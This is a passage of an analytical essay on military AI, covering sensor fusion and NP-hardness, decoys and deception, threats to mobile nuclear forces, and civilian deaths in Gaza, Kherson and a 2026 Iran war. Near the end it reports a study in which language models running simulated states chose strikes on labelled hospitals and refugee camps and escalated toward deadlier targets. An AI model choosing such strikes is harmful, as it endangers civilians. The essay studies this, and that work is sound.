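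The base-rate problem is also less serious when software looks for civilians instead of fighters. The software only has to detect people, not judge their role, and if it is wrong, the crew may lose a target or a few minutes. Machines already recognise people fairly well at close range and in good light, so the protective uses that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed are technically easier than drawing up a list of fighters.

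## Whether AI helps the side that searches or the side that hides

An army looking for a hidden missile launcher usually has to work out which of its photographs, radar tracks and radio intercepts came from the same vehicle. Optimists expect AI to do this for a whole theatre of war. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, recalls an earlier version of that hope. In 1996 Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Armies still manage to hide, even though that date has passed.

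Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such predictions fail for reasons better technology won't fix. He writes that computers "cannot be counted upon to" lift the fog of war. According to Lin, a security scholar at Stanford who admires the book, it gives two reasons: sensor data may be false, and combining the data may take too much computation. RAND's January 2026 report on future warfare also makes the argument about computation, but it isn't independent support, since RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists the report among his publications.

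### Matching detections to objects

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one picture. Its central task is data association, which *DeepDA* (2019) describes as working out which measurement belongs to which target. The software must also discard clutter, or detections that come from no target.

Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar moving trucks every few minutes. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the trucks in the first photograph with those in the second. With a third photograph, the number of ways to match the trucks across all the images rises to about 13 trillion, and with ten photographs it is about 10^59. For m objects in T images, the number is (m!)^(T−1). These counts assume that the sensor never misses a truck or produces a false detection.

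Some matching problems can be solved quickly even when the number of possibilities is huge. For two photographs of m trucks, standard methods find the best pairing in roughly m³ steps, or about 1,000 for ten trucks. They also work for a long series of photographs if the software scores each link separately, for example by the distance between one position and the next. The problem becomes hard when the score depends on three or more detections together, such as when the software checks whether a truck kept a steady speed. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Framework for Occlusion-Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) gives the general result that software can match two frames exactly and quickly, but that matching more than two is "NP-hard". *Machine Learning Methods for Solving Assignment Problems in Multi-Target Tracking* (Emami, 2018) describes the same difficulty when several sensors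 have each produced their own tracks and software must decide which tracks belong together.

### What NP-hard means

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses Facebook to explain the idea in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can quickly check whether 300 given users are all friends with one another, because there are only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

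NP is the class of problems whose answers are quick to check in this way. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast here if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it. Whether any does is the P versus NP question, and Fortnow advised readers in December 2026 not to expect AI to settle it soon.

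ScienceBlog's summary of RAND's argument, that no amount of processing power guarantees a solution in time to matter, is too strong. NP-hardness describes only how the work grows in the worst cases as problems get larger. An army needs an answer for the trucks in front of it, and most of those cases may be easy.

Tracking software makes matching easier by ruling out unlikely pairs. *Efficient Data Association and Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Object Tracking* (2020) lists usual shortcuts such as a maximum distance between two detections of the same object and a maximum number of missed detections in a row. A truck with a top speed of 60 kilometres an hour will be within a kilometre of its old position a minute later. If the ten trucks are several kilometres apart, each has only one possible match, so only one of the 3.6 million pairings remains.

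Lin accepts that a system might work well if commanders only met average cases. In war, though, the enemy can influence which cases they meet. Trucks that bunch together, swap places under trees and travel with decoys bring back the possibilities that the shortcuts removed. This is the best defence of Geist's argument, but making the problem harder can also endanger the hider, because ten trucks parked together are a better target than ten far apart.

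### What the proofs of October 2026 changed

Computer scientists used to make a stronger claim about how long hard problems must take. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. It held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so adding a certain number of variables always doubles this minimum.

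OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new method's running time depends mainly on a factor of 2 raised to a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n). For very large n, this exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so the running time grows more slowly than an exponential. It still grows much faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP stays open, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

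Sensor fusion is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the exponential time hypothesis. But claims that its worst cases must take exponential time have lost their support. Searchers gain nothing practical from this. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit in a computer's memory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the software people already use for such problems. But he also says we are running out of real-world problems that need P = NP, because other methods now deal with so many of them. We should therefore be cautious about inferring from a problem's NP-hardness that an army can't solve it in practice.

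The other way around the difficulty is to use an approximation method, which gives up on the best answer and guarantees one within some factor of it. For example, suppose cameras must be placed at road junctions so that every road has a camera at one end or the other. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) gives this problem, known as vertex cover, as one where assumptions such as the unique games conjecture rule out a guarantee meaningfully better than a factor of two. That conjecture was also proved in October 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among hundreds of results that OpenAI released at once. So some problems are hard even to approximate well, though the vertex cover result doesn't show that fusion is one of them.

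A good approximation can also be wrong. If two trucks pass close to each other, the correct matching of sightings to trucks and the one that swaps them may have nearly identical scores, so the software could be within 1% of the best score and still send a missile after the wrong truck.

### Information that no sensor collected

Suppose that two identical trucks, one carrying a missile, drive into a tunnel with two exits, and one leaves by each. The satellite records only positions. There are two ways to match the trucks that left with the trucks that entered, and any computer can compare them instantly. But the data do not make either match more likely, so neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would help.

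This argument is stronger than the one about complexity, and it applies to any AI, however intelligent. According to ScienceBlog, RAND also argues that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. False data causes a similar problem. Lin explains that an analyst needs a theory of which sources are unreliable to decide which reports to discount, and can't get that theory from the doubtful reports themselves. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* goes further and argues that some uncertainty would remain even with the best possible instruments, because in chaotic systems tiny unmeasured differences grow until they change the outcome. An army searching for trucks will usually run short of sensors long before chaos limits what it can know.

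The argument has its own weakness, because the searcher can gather more information, for instance by putting a camera in the tunnel. The searcher may also have more information than it realises. A truck carrying a missile might sit slightly lower on its springs, and software could detect this in photographs that analysts had already filed away. AI can't extract more information than the data contains, but nobody knows in advance how much that is. Which side does better then depends on whether the searcher can add useful information faster than the hider can remove or falsify it, and on the resources this takes.

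### Launchers and decoys

In a hypothetical case, an army has 50 missile launchers and 450 decoys. The enemy's sensor flags 90% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys, so 45 of its 135 alarms, or one third, are real. Better software then cuts the share of decoys flagged to 5%, and the share of alarms that are real doubles to two thirds. The army responds by increasing its decoys to 1,800, and the share of real alarms falls back to one third. The last column assumes that the enemy has 60 missiles, fires them at randomly chosen alarms and destroys whatever it aims at.

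| Decoys | Decoys flagged | Real alarms | False alarms, on average | Real share | Launchers destroyed by 60 missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 450 | 20% | 45 | 90 | one third | 20 |
| 450 | 5% | 45 | 22.5 | two thirds | 40 |
| 1,800 | 5% | 45 | 90 | one third | 20 |

The hider needed four times as many decoys to cancel a fourfold improvement in the software. Which side spends more depends on the prices of decoys and missiles. If the attacker fires at every alarm, an error rate of 5% means that each decoy draws a twentieth of a missile on average. If a missile costs $1 million, each decoy wastes an average of $50,000 of the attacker's money, so the hider spends less than the attacker wastes only if a decoy costs less than that. At the old error rate of 20%, the limit was $200,000, so the hider needs much cheaper decoys against the better software.

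Besides wasting missiles, decoys can save launchers. If the attacker has only 60 missiles, the 1,350 extra decoys save 20 launchers. At $50,000 each, the decoys cost $67.5 million, or about $3.4 million per launcher saved, which could be a bargain if the launchers are hard to replace.

The searcher has some advantages that the table leaves out. It can copy improved software to every sensor for almost nothing, while the hider has to build, move and maintain each new decoy. It can also send a drone for a second look before firing a missile. Adding different kinds of sensor also makes decoys more expensive. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) cites an old intelligence maxim that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. An inflatable launcher might fool a camera, but it would also need a heater, reflectors and a transmitter to fool a heat sensor,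 a radar and a radio receiver.

The hider can make better decoys instead of more of them, or disguise the launchers so that the sensor flags fewer than 90% of them. If it disguises them as delivery lorries, the sensor will mistake some real delivery lorries for launchers, which can endanger their drivers even if neither side intends to harm civilians.

### Fog-of-war machines

Military deception has usually been the work of amateurs. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) quotes a description of British deception planners in the Second World War as working like students preparing a hoax, though the planners did convince Germany that the Allies would land at Calais instead of Normandy. Geist and Blumenthal proposed that AI could make deception systematic through a "fog-of-war machine", an automated planner that tries to make the enemy's information worse.

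According to ScienceBlog's description of the RAND report, such a system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic, and occasionally let the enemy detect something real if that added to the confusion. The planner would treat this as an optimisation problem and keep solving it as conditions changed. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, also describes faked intercepts and objects altered to mislead recognition software.

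The hider could produce the fakes with a generative adversarial network, which is two programs trained against each other. The first produces imitations, the second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. The method is known for faking photographs of faces, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate how a launcher appears to a sensor. The hider could also mix artificial features into its real radio traffic, so that the enemy has no clean examples for training a detector of fakes.

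Geist and Blumenthal expect the hider to have the advantage because it can study its own forces as closely as it likes, while the searcher has to learn about them from noisy and possibly false data. They also thought the fusion methods then in use were easy to exploit. Those methods worked fairly well where there was little clutter but much worse in difficult conditions, and an enemy could target their approximations.

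But the hider also lacks information. It knows where its launchers are but not how they look to the enemy's software. A planner that can't observe the enemy's screens has little feedback to optimise against, and Ryan and Singer's maxims also call for feedback. If the enemy has seen through a deception, the resources spent on it are wasted, and the hider may keep trusting it.

The maxims also advise making the victim certain of something false, where possible, rather than less sure of the truth. Much of what a fog-of-war machine would do is make him less sure. It could still protect launchers, because an attacker with 135 alarms and 60 missiles can't strike at every alarm, even if he knows that most of them are false.

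A 2021 paper from the Australian Department of Defence concluded that AI's main use in combat over the short to medium term would be to "find and fool", because AI is better and faster than people at finding things in clutter and can itself be fooled. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed an opponent's systems bad data, and to recognise when their own machines are wrong. This training shows that China takes deceiving AI seriously, but not how well the deception would work against American sensors.

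### Deception in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a useful case because both sides constantly watch the front with drones, and Ukraine can also use commercial satellites. Ryan and Singer report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people deciding what to shoot at. Here the roles in the table above change, because the defender has to tell real drones from decoys and has a limited number of interceptors.

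In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The loudspeakers played recorded voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line.

Ukraine's offensive into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 was a deception on a larger scale. Beforehand, Ukraine encouraged both Russia and its own allies to believe that it could no longer mount a big attack. Better sensors might have given Russia more evidence, but data does least to reduce uncertainty about intent. A commander who is sure that no attack is coming will find some other explanation for a column of vehicles.

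These cases show that deception still works on a heavily watched battlefield. They are much weaker evidence for fog-of-war machines, because recorded voices, cheap drones and a false impression of weakness don't require AI. The cases are also a biased sample, because people write about the deceptions that worked, and an army that saw through one may keep quiet so that the enemy tries it again.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

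Nuclear forces are the hardest targets to find, and finding them would matter most. Several states keep some of their nuclear weapons mobile, on submarines or trucks, so that no enemy can destroy the whole arsenal in a first strike. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that new technologies could together allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race.

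Lin quotes others with the same worry. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, thinks ubiquitous sensors and big-data analysis are making even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. The strategist Paul Bracken expects large gains from using AI to combine many kinds of sensor data. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, adds that an attacker might then destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons such as drones and hypersonic missiles, which would make such a strike easier to order. AI might also learn the routines crews follow when moving their launchers, which would leave much less ground to search. Crews could respond by using a random number generator to pick their routes.

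To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find every weapon, tell it from the decoys, track it until the strike arrived, and destroy nearly all of the weapons before anyone could order a launch. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs weapons that are already nearby or that can be retargeted in flight.

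It would also need extraordinary reliability. If a state has N launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is p^N. For 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Survivors, on average | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real failures would be correlated. If the strike depended on one fusion system, a single successful deception could save dozens of launchers, while a system that worked perfectly might find them all. The attacker would also have to estimate p without having rehearsed the strike against an enemy who was trying to hide. Military software has produced badly wrong estimates of its own reliability before, as with the US Air Force's missile-recognition program.

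Small nuclear forces are in more danger. Britain normally has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker who could strike the others in port would need to find and destroy only one at sea. But a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so missing it would be disastrous for the attacker.

This is why a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. One missile could destroy a city, so the defender only has to leave the attacker unable to rule out that any would survive. Deterrence could still fail. Missile defences might stop a handful of missiles, though not a full salvo. The surviving crews might never receive an order to fire. And a leader who believes the other side is about to launch may strike first to reduce the damage, even without expecting to escape it altogether.

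Lin thinks it absurd to suppose that a state would do nothing as its nuclear forces became vulnerable. Radar led to jamming and low flying, and missile defences led to missiles with several warheads and decoys. Geist argues that AI would help most with inventing such countermeasures, because a state can test them against its own weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear of preventive strikes. The past examples are reassuring only if the hider has time to respond. States keep missile submarines in service for decades, and a searcher whose methods improved greatly in a year or two might get far ahead before its rival noticed.

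Even if the hiders keep up, the world may still be tense. Insight Turkey quotes Geist's conclusion that states will have to seek security "by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". But the methods that hide a missile from attack can also hide preparations to launch it, and a government that can't tell the two apart may keep its own missiles ready to fire at short notice.

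## Whether accuracy is used to spare civilians or to strike more often

If the searching side gets ahead and its software identifies targets more reliably, a smaller share of its strikes will hit the wrong people. But the number of civilians who die also depends on how many strikes the army carries out and how many bystanders it accepts killing in each one, and commanders can raise both as soon as they have the software.

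### A model of civilian deaths

Let N be the number of strikes and e the share that hit a wrong target. Let h be the number of civilians who die in such a mistaken strike, and c the number who die incidentally when the target is right. Then:

expected civilian deaths = N × [e × h + (1 − e) × c]

In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, 10 hit the wrong target. Each mistaken strike kills four civilians and each correct one kills two. The mistaken strikes kill 40 civilians and the correct ones kill 180, or 220 in total. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time but keeps h, the number of civilians killed by each mistaken strike, at four.

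| | Strikes | Wrong targets | Civilians killed per correct strike | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 10% | 2 | 220 |
| Half the errors | 100 | 5% | 2 | 210 |
| Half the errors, three times the strikes | 300 | 5% | 2 | 630 |
| No errors at all | 100 | 0% | 2 | 200 |
| Same errors, half the incidental deaths | 100 | 10% | 1 | 130 |

Halving the errors saves only ten people, because most deaths come from strikes on the right target. About five extra strikes would cancel the gain. Accuracy matters much more when mistakes are very deadly, as at Minab. If each mistaken strike killed 40 civilians, halving the errors would cut deaths from 580 to 390, but tripling the number of strikes would then raise them to 1,170.

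Software can lower e, but commanders set N and c when they decide how many of the available targets to attack and how many bystanders to risk for each. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so it doesn't limit how many strikes an army can carry out if it judges each one acceptable. Policy also affects e, which depends on how much checking staff must do before they accept the software's suggestions.

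### The Gospel and Lavender

The best-documented test of the model is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Two Israel Defense Forces (IDF) systems have drawn most of the attention. According to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps build files on fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps build files on people.

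The fullest description of how these systems work comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, which drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to analyse intercepted communications, satellite images, social media and sensor readings, and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a kind of fabric that Hamas used to cover the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said this did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst then vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's list of places and people to strike.

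Lavender's risk score is the estimated likelihood, as a percentage, that a person belongs to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or being named in Hamas files raises the score. Yuval Abraham, the Israeli journalist who first described the system, reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024) that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* cites 37,000 potential targets and a known error rate of 10% from that reporting. If both figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people.

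A list of 37,000 names has to include the lowest ranks. Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000, so the list would cover nearly everyone in Hamas and many in Islamic Jihad. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, officers said that most senior Hamas figures go into the tunnels when a war starts, and that the Gospel made it possible to find and bomb the homes of junior members instead.

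Staff also checked Lavender's predictions less. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began, and a soldier said that some units attacked without any. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was a man. To find the people on the list, soldiers compared live photographs taken inside homes with pictures in the database. The soldier thought the facial matches were accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active in Hamas, which a facial match cannot show.

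### How many civilian deaths the army accepted

The strongest evidence on how many civilian deaths the Israeli army was willing to accept comes from The New York Times. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army also dropped its limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, according to a Reuters summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

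Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander, according to Common Dreams. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the figure for a junior militant at about 15.

The sources disagree about the earlier limit on civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said that in 2014 it was one civilian for a high-level militant, while a source told +972 Magazine that earlier operations allowed dozens for a senior official. Both accounts describe a large increase. A security official said that in his time the army might approve a strike on a home where it expected five civilian deaths, but only if a senior commander lived there.

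The forecasts could also be too low. A soldier told the Post that in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit estimated how full the buildings were by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If 10,000 people normally live in a district and the tower registers 2,000 phones, the program calculates 20% and shows green. But if only half the people still there have a working phone, which is quite possible where many are children and the power is off, the true figure is 40%. Even a correct average for the district would be a poor guide to any one building, which might be full of families who had fled from the others.

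### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (2024) denies that either system selects targets. In an explanation last updated in October 2026, it describes them as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence they already have. It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike, never by category, and that the tools make mistakes less likely.

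The IDF told the Guardian, in a reply it has also published, that Lavender is "simply a database", and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also said that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Much of this is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the army describes its rules, while the officers described how some units behaved in the first months of the war. The published rules require an independent examination but don't set a minimum number of sources, so an army could cut the number from two to one without breaking them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, regard the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of a longer process. Mimran later told the Post that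 AI was a game-changer for pace, but he didn't think it was one for quality.

The accounts do conflict on one point, whether Lavender makes predictions. Three people told the Post that it scores people on how likely they are to be militants, which is hard to describe as anything but a prediction. The military has also changed its emphasis. In November 2023 it advertised the Gospel as a way to produce targets "at a fast pace", but it now stresses that the system produces none on its own.

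### How well supported the claims are

Some of these claims rest on official statements and others on one or two anonymous people.

| Claim | Support | Israeli military's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both systems exist and help analysts find targets | Official statements and several outlets | Confirms it |
| The Gospel speeds up the production of targets | A military statement and an interview with a former chief of staff | Confirms it, but says that people identify the targets |
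| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike | More than 100 interviews for Kingsley, and similar figures from Abraham and Breaking the Silence | Says it judges each strike individually |
| Lavender scores people as likely militants | Six officers who spoke to Abraham and three people who spoke to the Post | Denies it |
| Lavender flagged 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% | Abraham's officers | Denies that it is a list of people to attack |
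| The army cut the required human sources from two to one | Two people who spoke to the Post | Says analysts must verify every target |
| Sometimes the only check was that the target was male | One person who spoke to the Post | Same reply |

+972 had shared its officers' accounts of Lavender with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's report isn't independent confirmation. The officers' anonymity is no reason to dismiss their accounts, since disclosing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But nobody outside the army has checked Lavender's error rate. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Gaza*, a shorter statement on the same tools, the organisation said it could not document when and where the army used them, or what other intelligence the army combined with them.

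The death toll depends very little on the error rate, which is the weakest claim. If the army bombs men at home, and a wrongly flagged man lives with as many civilians as a real militant does, a mistaken strike kills one more civilian than a correct one, the man himself. Then h = c + 1, and the formula simplifies to N × (c + e). If 15 bystanders die in each strike, a 10% error rate raises civilian deaths per strike from 15 to 15.1. The error rate matters a great deal to the people wrongly on the list and their families. But improving Lavender would have saved far fewer people than lowering the limit on civilian deaths per strike, which supports Lindsay's view that the rules of engagement explain more of the deaths than trust in the software does.

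### Strikes and deaths in Gaza

The army's own figures show how much N grew. +972 Magazine compared the first 35 days of the war with four earlier operations in Gaza, and the last column is calculated from its numbers.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
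| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army first used the Gospel in combat in 2021, yet it struck no more targets per day that year than it had in 2008 or 2012. But the software does seem to have ended a shortage of targets. Intelligence officers told +972 that the air force had run out of targets with any military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had sometimes produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. In 2023 the target bank ran low again, and two people told the Post that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a pause. By mid-December the army had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

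The decision to use that supply was political and military. On 9 October the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence officers said the army bombed these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Finding a tower block with a Hamas office in it does not require AI. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, confirmed that where an enemy was present, the army had stopped "roof knocking", or firing a small warning shot at a building before destroying it.

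Deaths per target also rose. The UN had recorded 11,078 Palestinian deaths by 11 November 2023, or about 0.74 for each of the 15,000 targets. In 2014 its investigators counted about 2,250, or roughly 0.4 per target. There were about two and a half times as many targets as in 2014 and nearly twice as many deaths per target, so about five times as many people died, in a shorter time. The comparison is rough because the totals include fighters and people who died in ground combat, and the army may not have counted targets the same way in both wars.

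An average of less than one death per strike is compatible with a limit of 20, because the limit affects only the deadliest strikes and most strikes probably killed nobody. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 in total. If the forecasts were accurate, a strict limit would have blocked many such strikes and left most others unaffected.

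Supporters of the technology reply that a faster campaign can shorten a war. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the sooner Israel removes its enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. In the model's terms, a high daily rate could still mean a smaller N over the whole war. That didn't happen in Gaza, where the war lasted two years, interrupted by truces that broke down, until the ceasefire of October 2025. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make targeting much more accurate, but concludes that Israel used it more for speed.

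The United States has also increased its strikes. American strikes in Somalia became more frequent in the years after Maven was first used there. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the pace of American precision strikes on Iran as unprecedented for the country in modern times and apparently made possible by AI.

### The dispute over civilian shares

The Gaza Health Ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians in its count of the dead. The Israeli military says Hamas controls the ministry and its data are full of inconsistencies, although +972 found in 2023 that the ministry's totals were close to Israeli estimates. The larger disagreement is over how many of the dead were fighters.

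+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 the army had listed 7,330 fighters as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Those 8,900 fighters were about 17% of the roughly 53,000 dead whom Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. That leaves 83% as the civilian share, or about five civilians for each fighter.

The subtraction counts a dead man as a civilian unless the army had identified him as a fighter, so it probably overstates the civilian share. But even if Israel had killed twice as many fighters as its database showed, civilians would still make up about two thirds of the dead. The army also linked each death it considered certain to a specific piece of intelligence, so this part of the list is harder to dismiss than a round number given at a press conference.

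The civilian share of deaths seems to have risen later. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks political violence, on the offensive that began in March 2025. This ratio of fifteen civilians to each fighter is an average over a campaign that included ground fighting, so it can't be compared directly with the reported limit of fifteen civilians for a single strike on a junior militant.

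None of these figures shows what Israel would have done without AI. It might have struck fewer targets, or struck as many using less precise information. But the figures rule out the simplest form of the optimists' claim, that an army with advanced targeting software will kill few civilians.

### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

The model assumes that the attacker wants to hit fighters, which isn't always so. In 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported on attacks by small Russian drones since July 2024 in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro from Russian forces. The drones sent live video to their pilots, who could see that the people below were civilians. The pilots went after people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and struck ambulances. The attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians by May 2025, and the commission concluded that Russian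 forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians. Russia denies targeting civilians.

The pilots count these strikes as hitting the right target, but under the law every target was wrong, so e is 100% and the expected toll is N × h. A sharper camera or a steadier drone then increases deaths, because fewer attacks miss.

People flew these drones, so the attacks are evidence about precision, not about AI. But AI could make such attacks worse, because "last mile" guidance would defeat jamming, one of the few defences a town has against small drones. Arkin's robot would not attack a cyclist, but only an army that wanted such a restraint would install it.

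### Language models choosing targets

In Kherson, the person choosing each target could see what it was. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recreated that condition in a simulated war to test three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The companies that made them all had contracts with the Pentagon.

Each simulation had six unnamed countries in an air war, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, and another program summarised the results for the next turn. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

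He gave every dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, based on the average of three real attacks on that kind of target. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. He then counted the civilian targets and the dual-use targets a model struck per simulation, and recorded the average casualty value of those strikes and the highest value in each simulation.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
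| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six countries chose three actions on each of 14 turns. That makes 252 choices, so even LLaMA picked a civilian target less than 2% of the time. But the strikes on civilian targets came in clusters. Gemini struck civilian targets in only about five of its 30 simulations, and in those it struck more than five on average. One possible reason is that countries retaliated in kind, though Drinkall didn't test this.

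The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each kind of target had a fixed value, so the models shifted to deadlier kinds of target as the war continued. A planning assistant that behaved this way would be most dangerous late in a campaign, when tired staff might rely on it most.

The menu in this experiment labelled every target, so the models selected hospitals and refugee camps that were identified as such. Better recognition software would not have prevented those strikes. The menu may have encouraged them, however, since half of the options were strikes. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, so his results don't show whether officers with the same menu would have been more restrained. All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, LLaMA struck nearly four times as many civilian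 targets as Gemini in the same scenarios with the same instructions, so an army's choice of model affects how often its planning staff will receive suggestions to strike such targets.

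## Whether human checks hold when targeting speeds up

Armies rely on people to reject bad suggestions, whether they come from a language model or an old file. In the 2026 war against Iran, American officers were supposed to review every target, but on the first day commanders approved a strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab. Journalists have since traced the mistake through most of the steps where someone could have caught it.

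### Maven in the Iran war

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the Maven Smart System processed satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other data feeds, and produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day. The American and Israeli attack hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Klare writes that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets of American strikes in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

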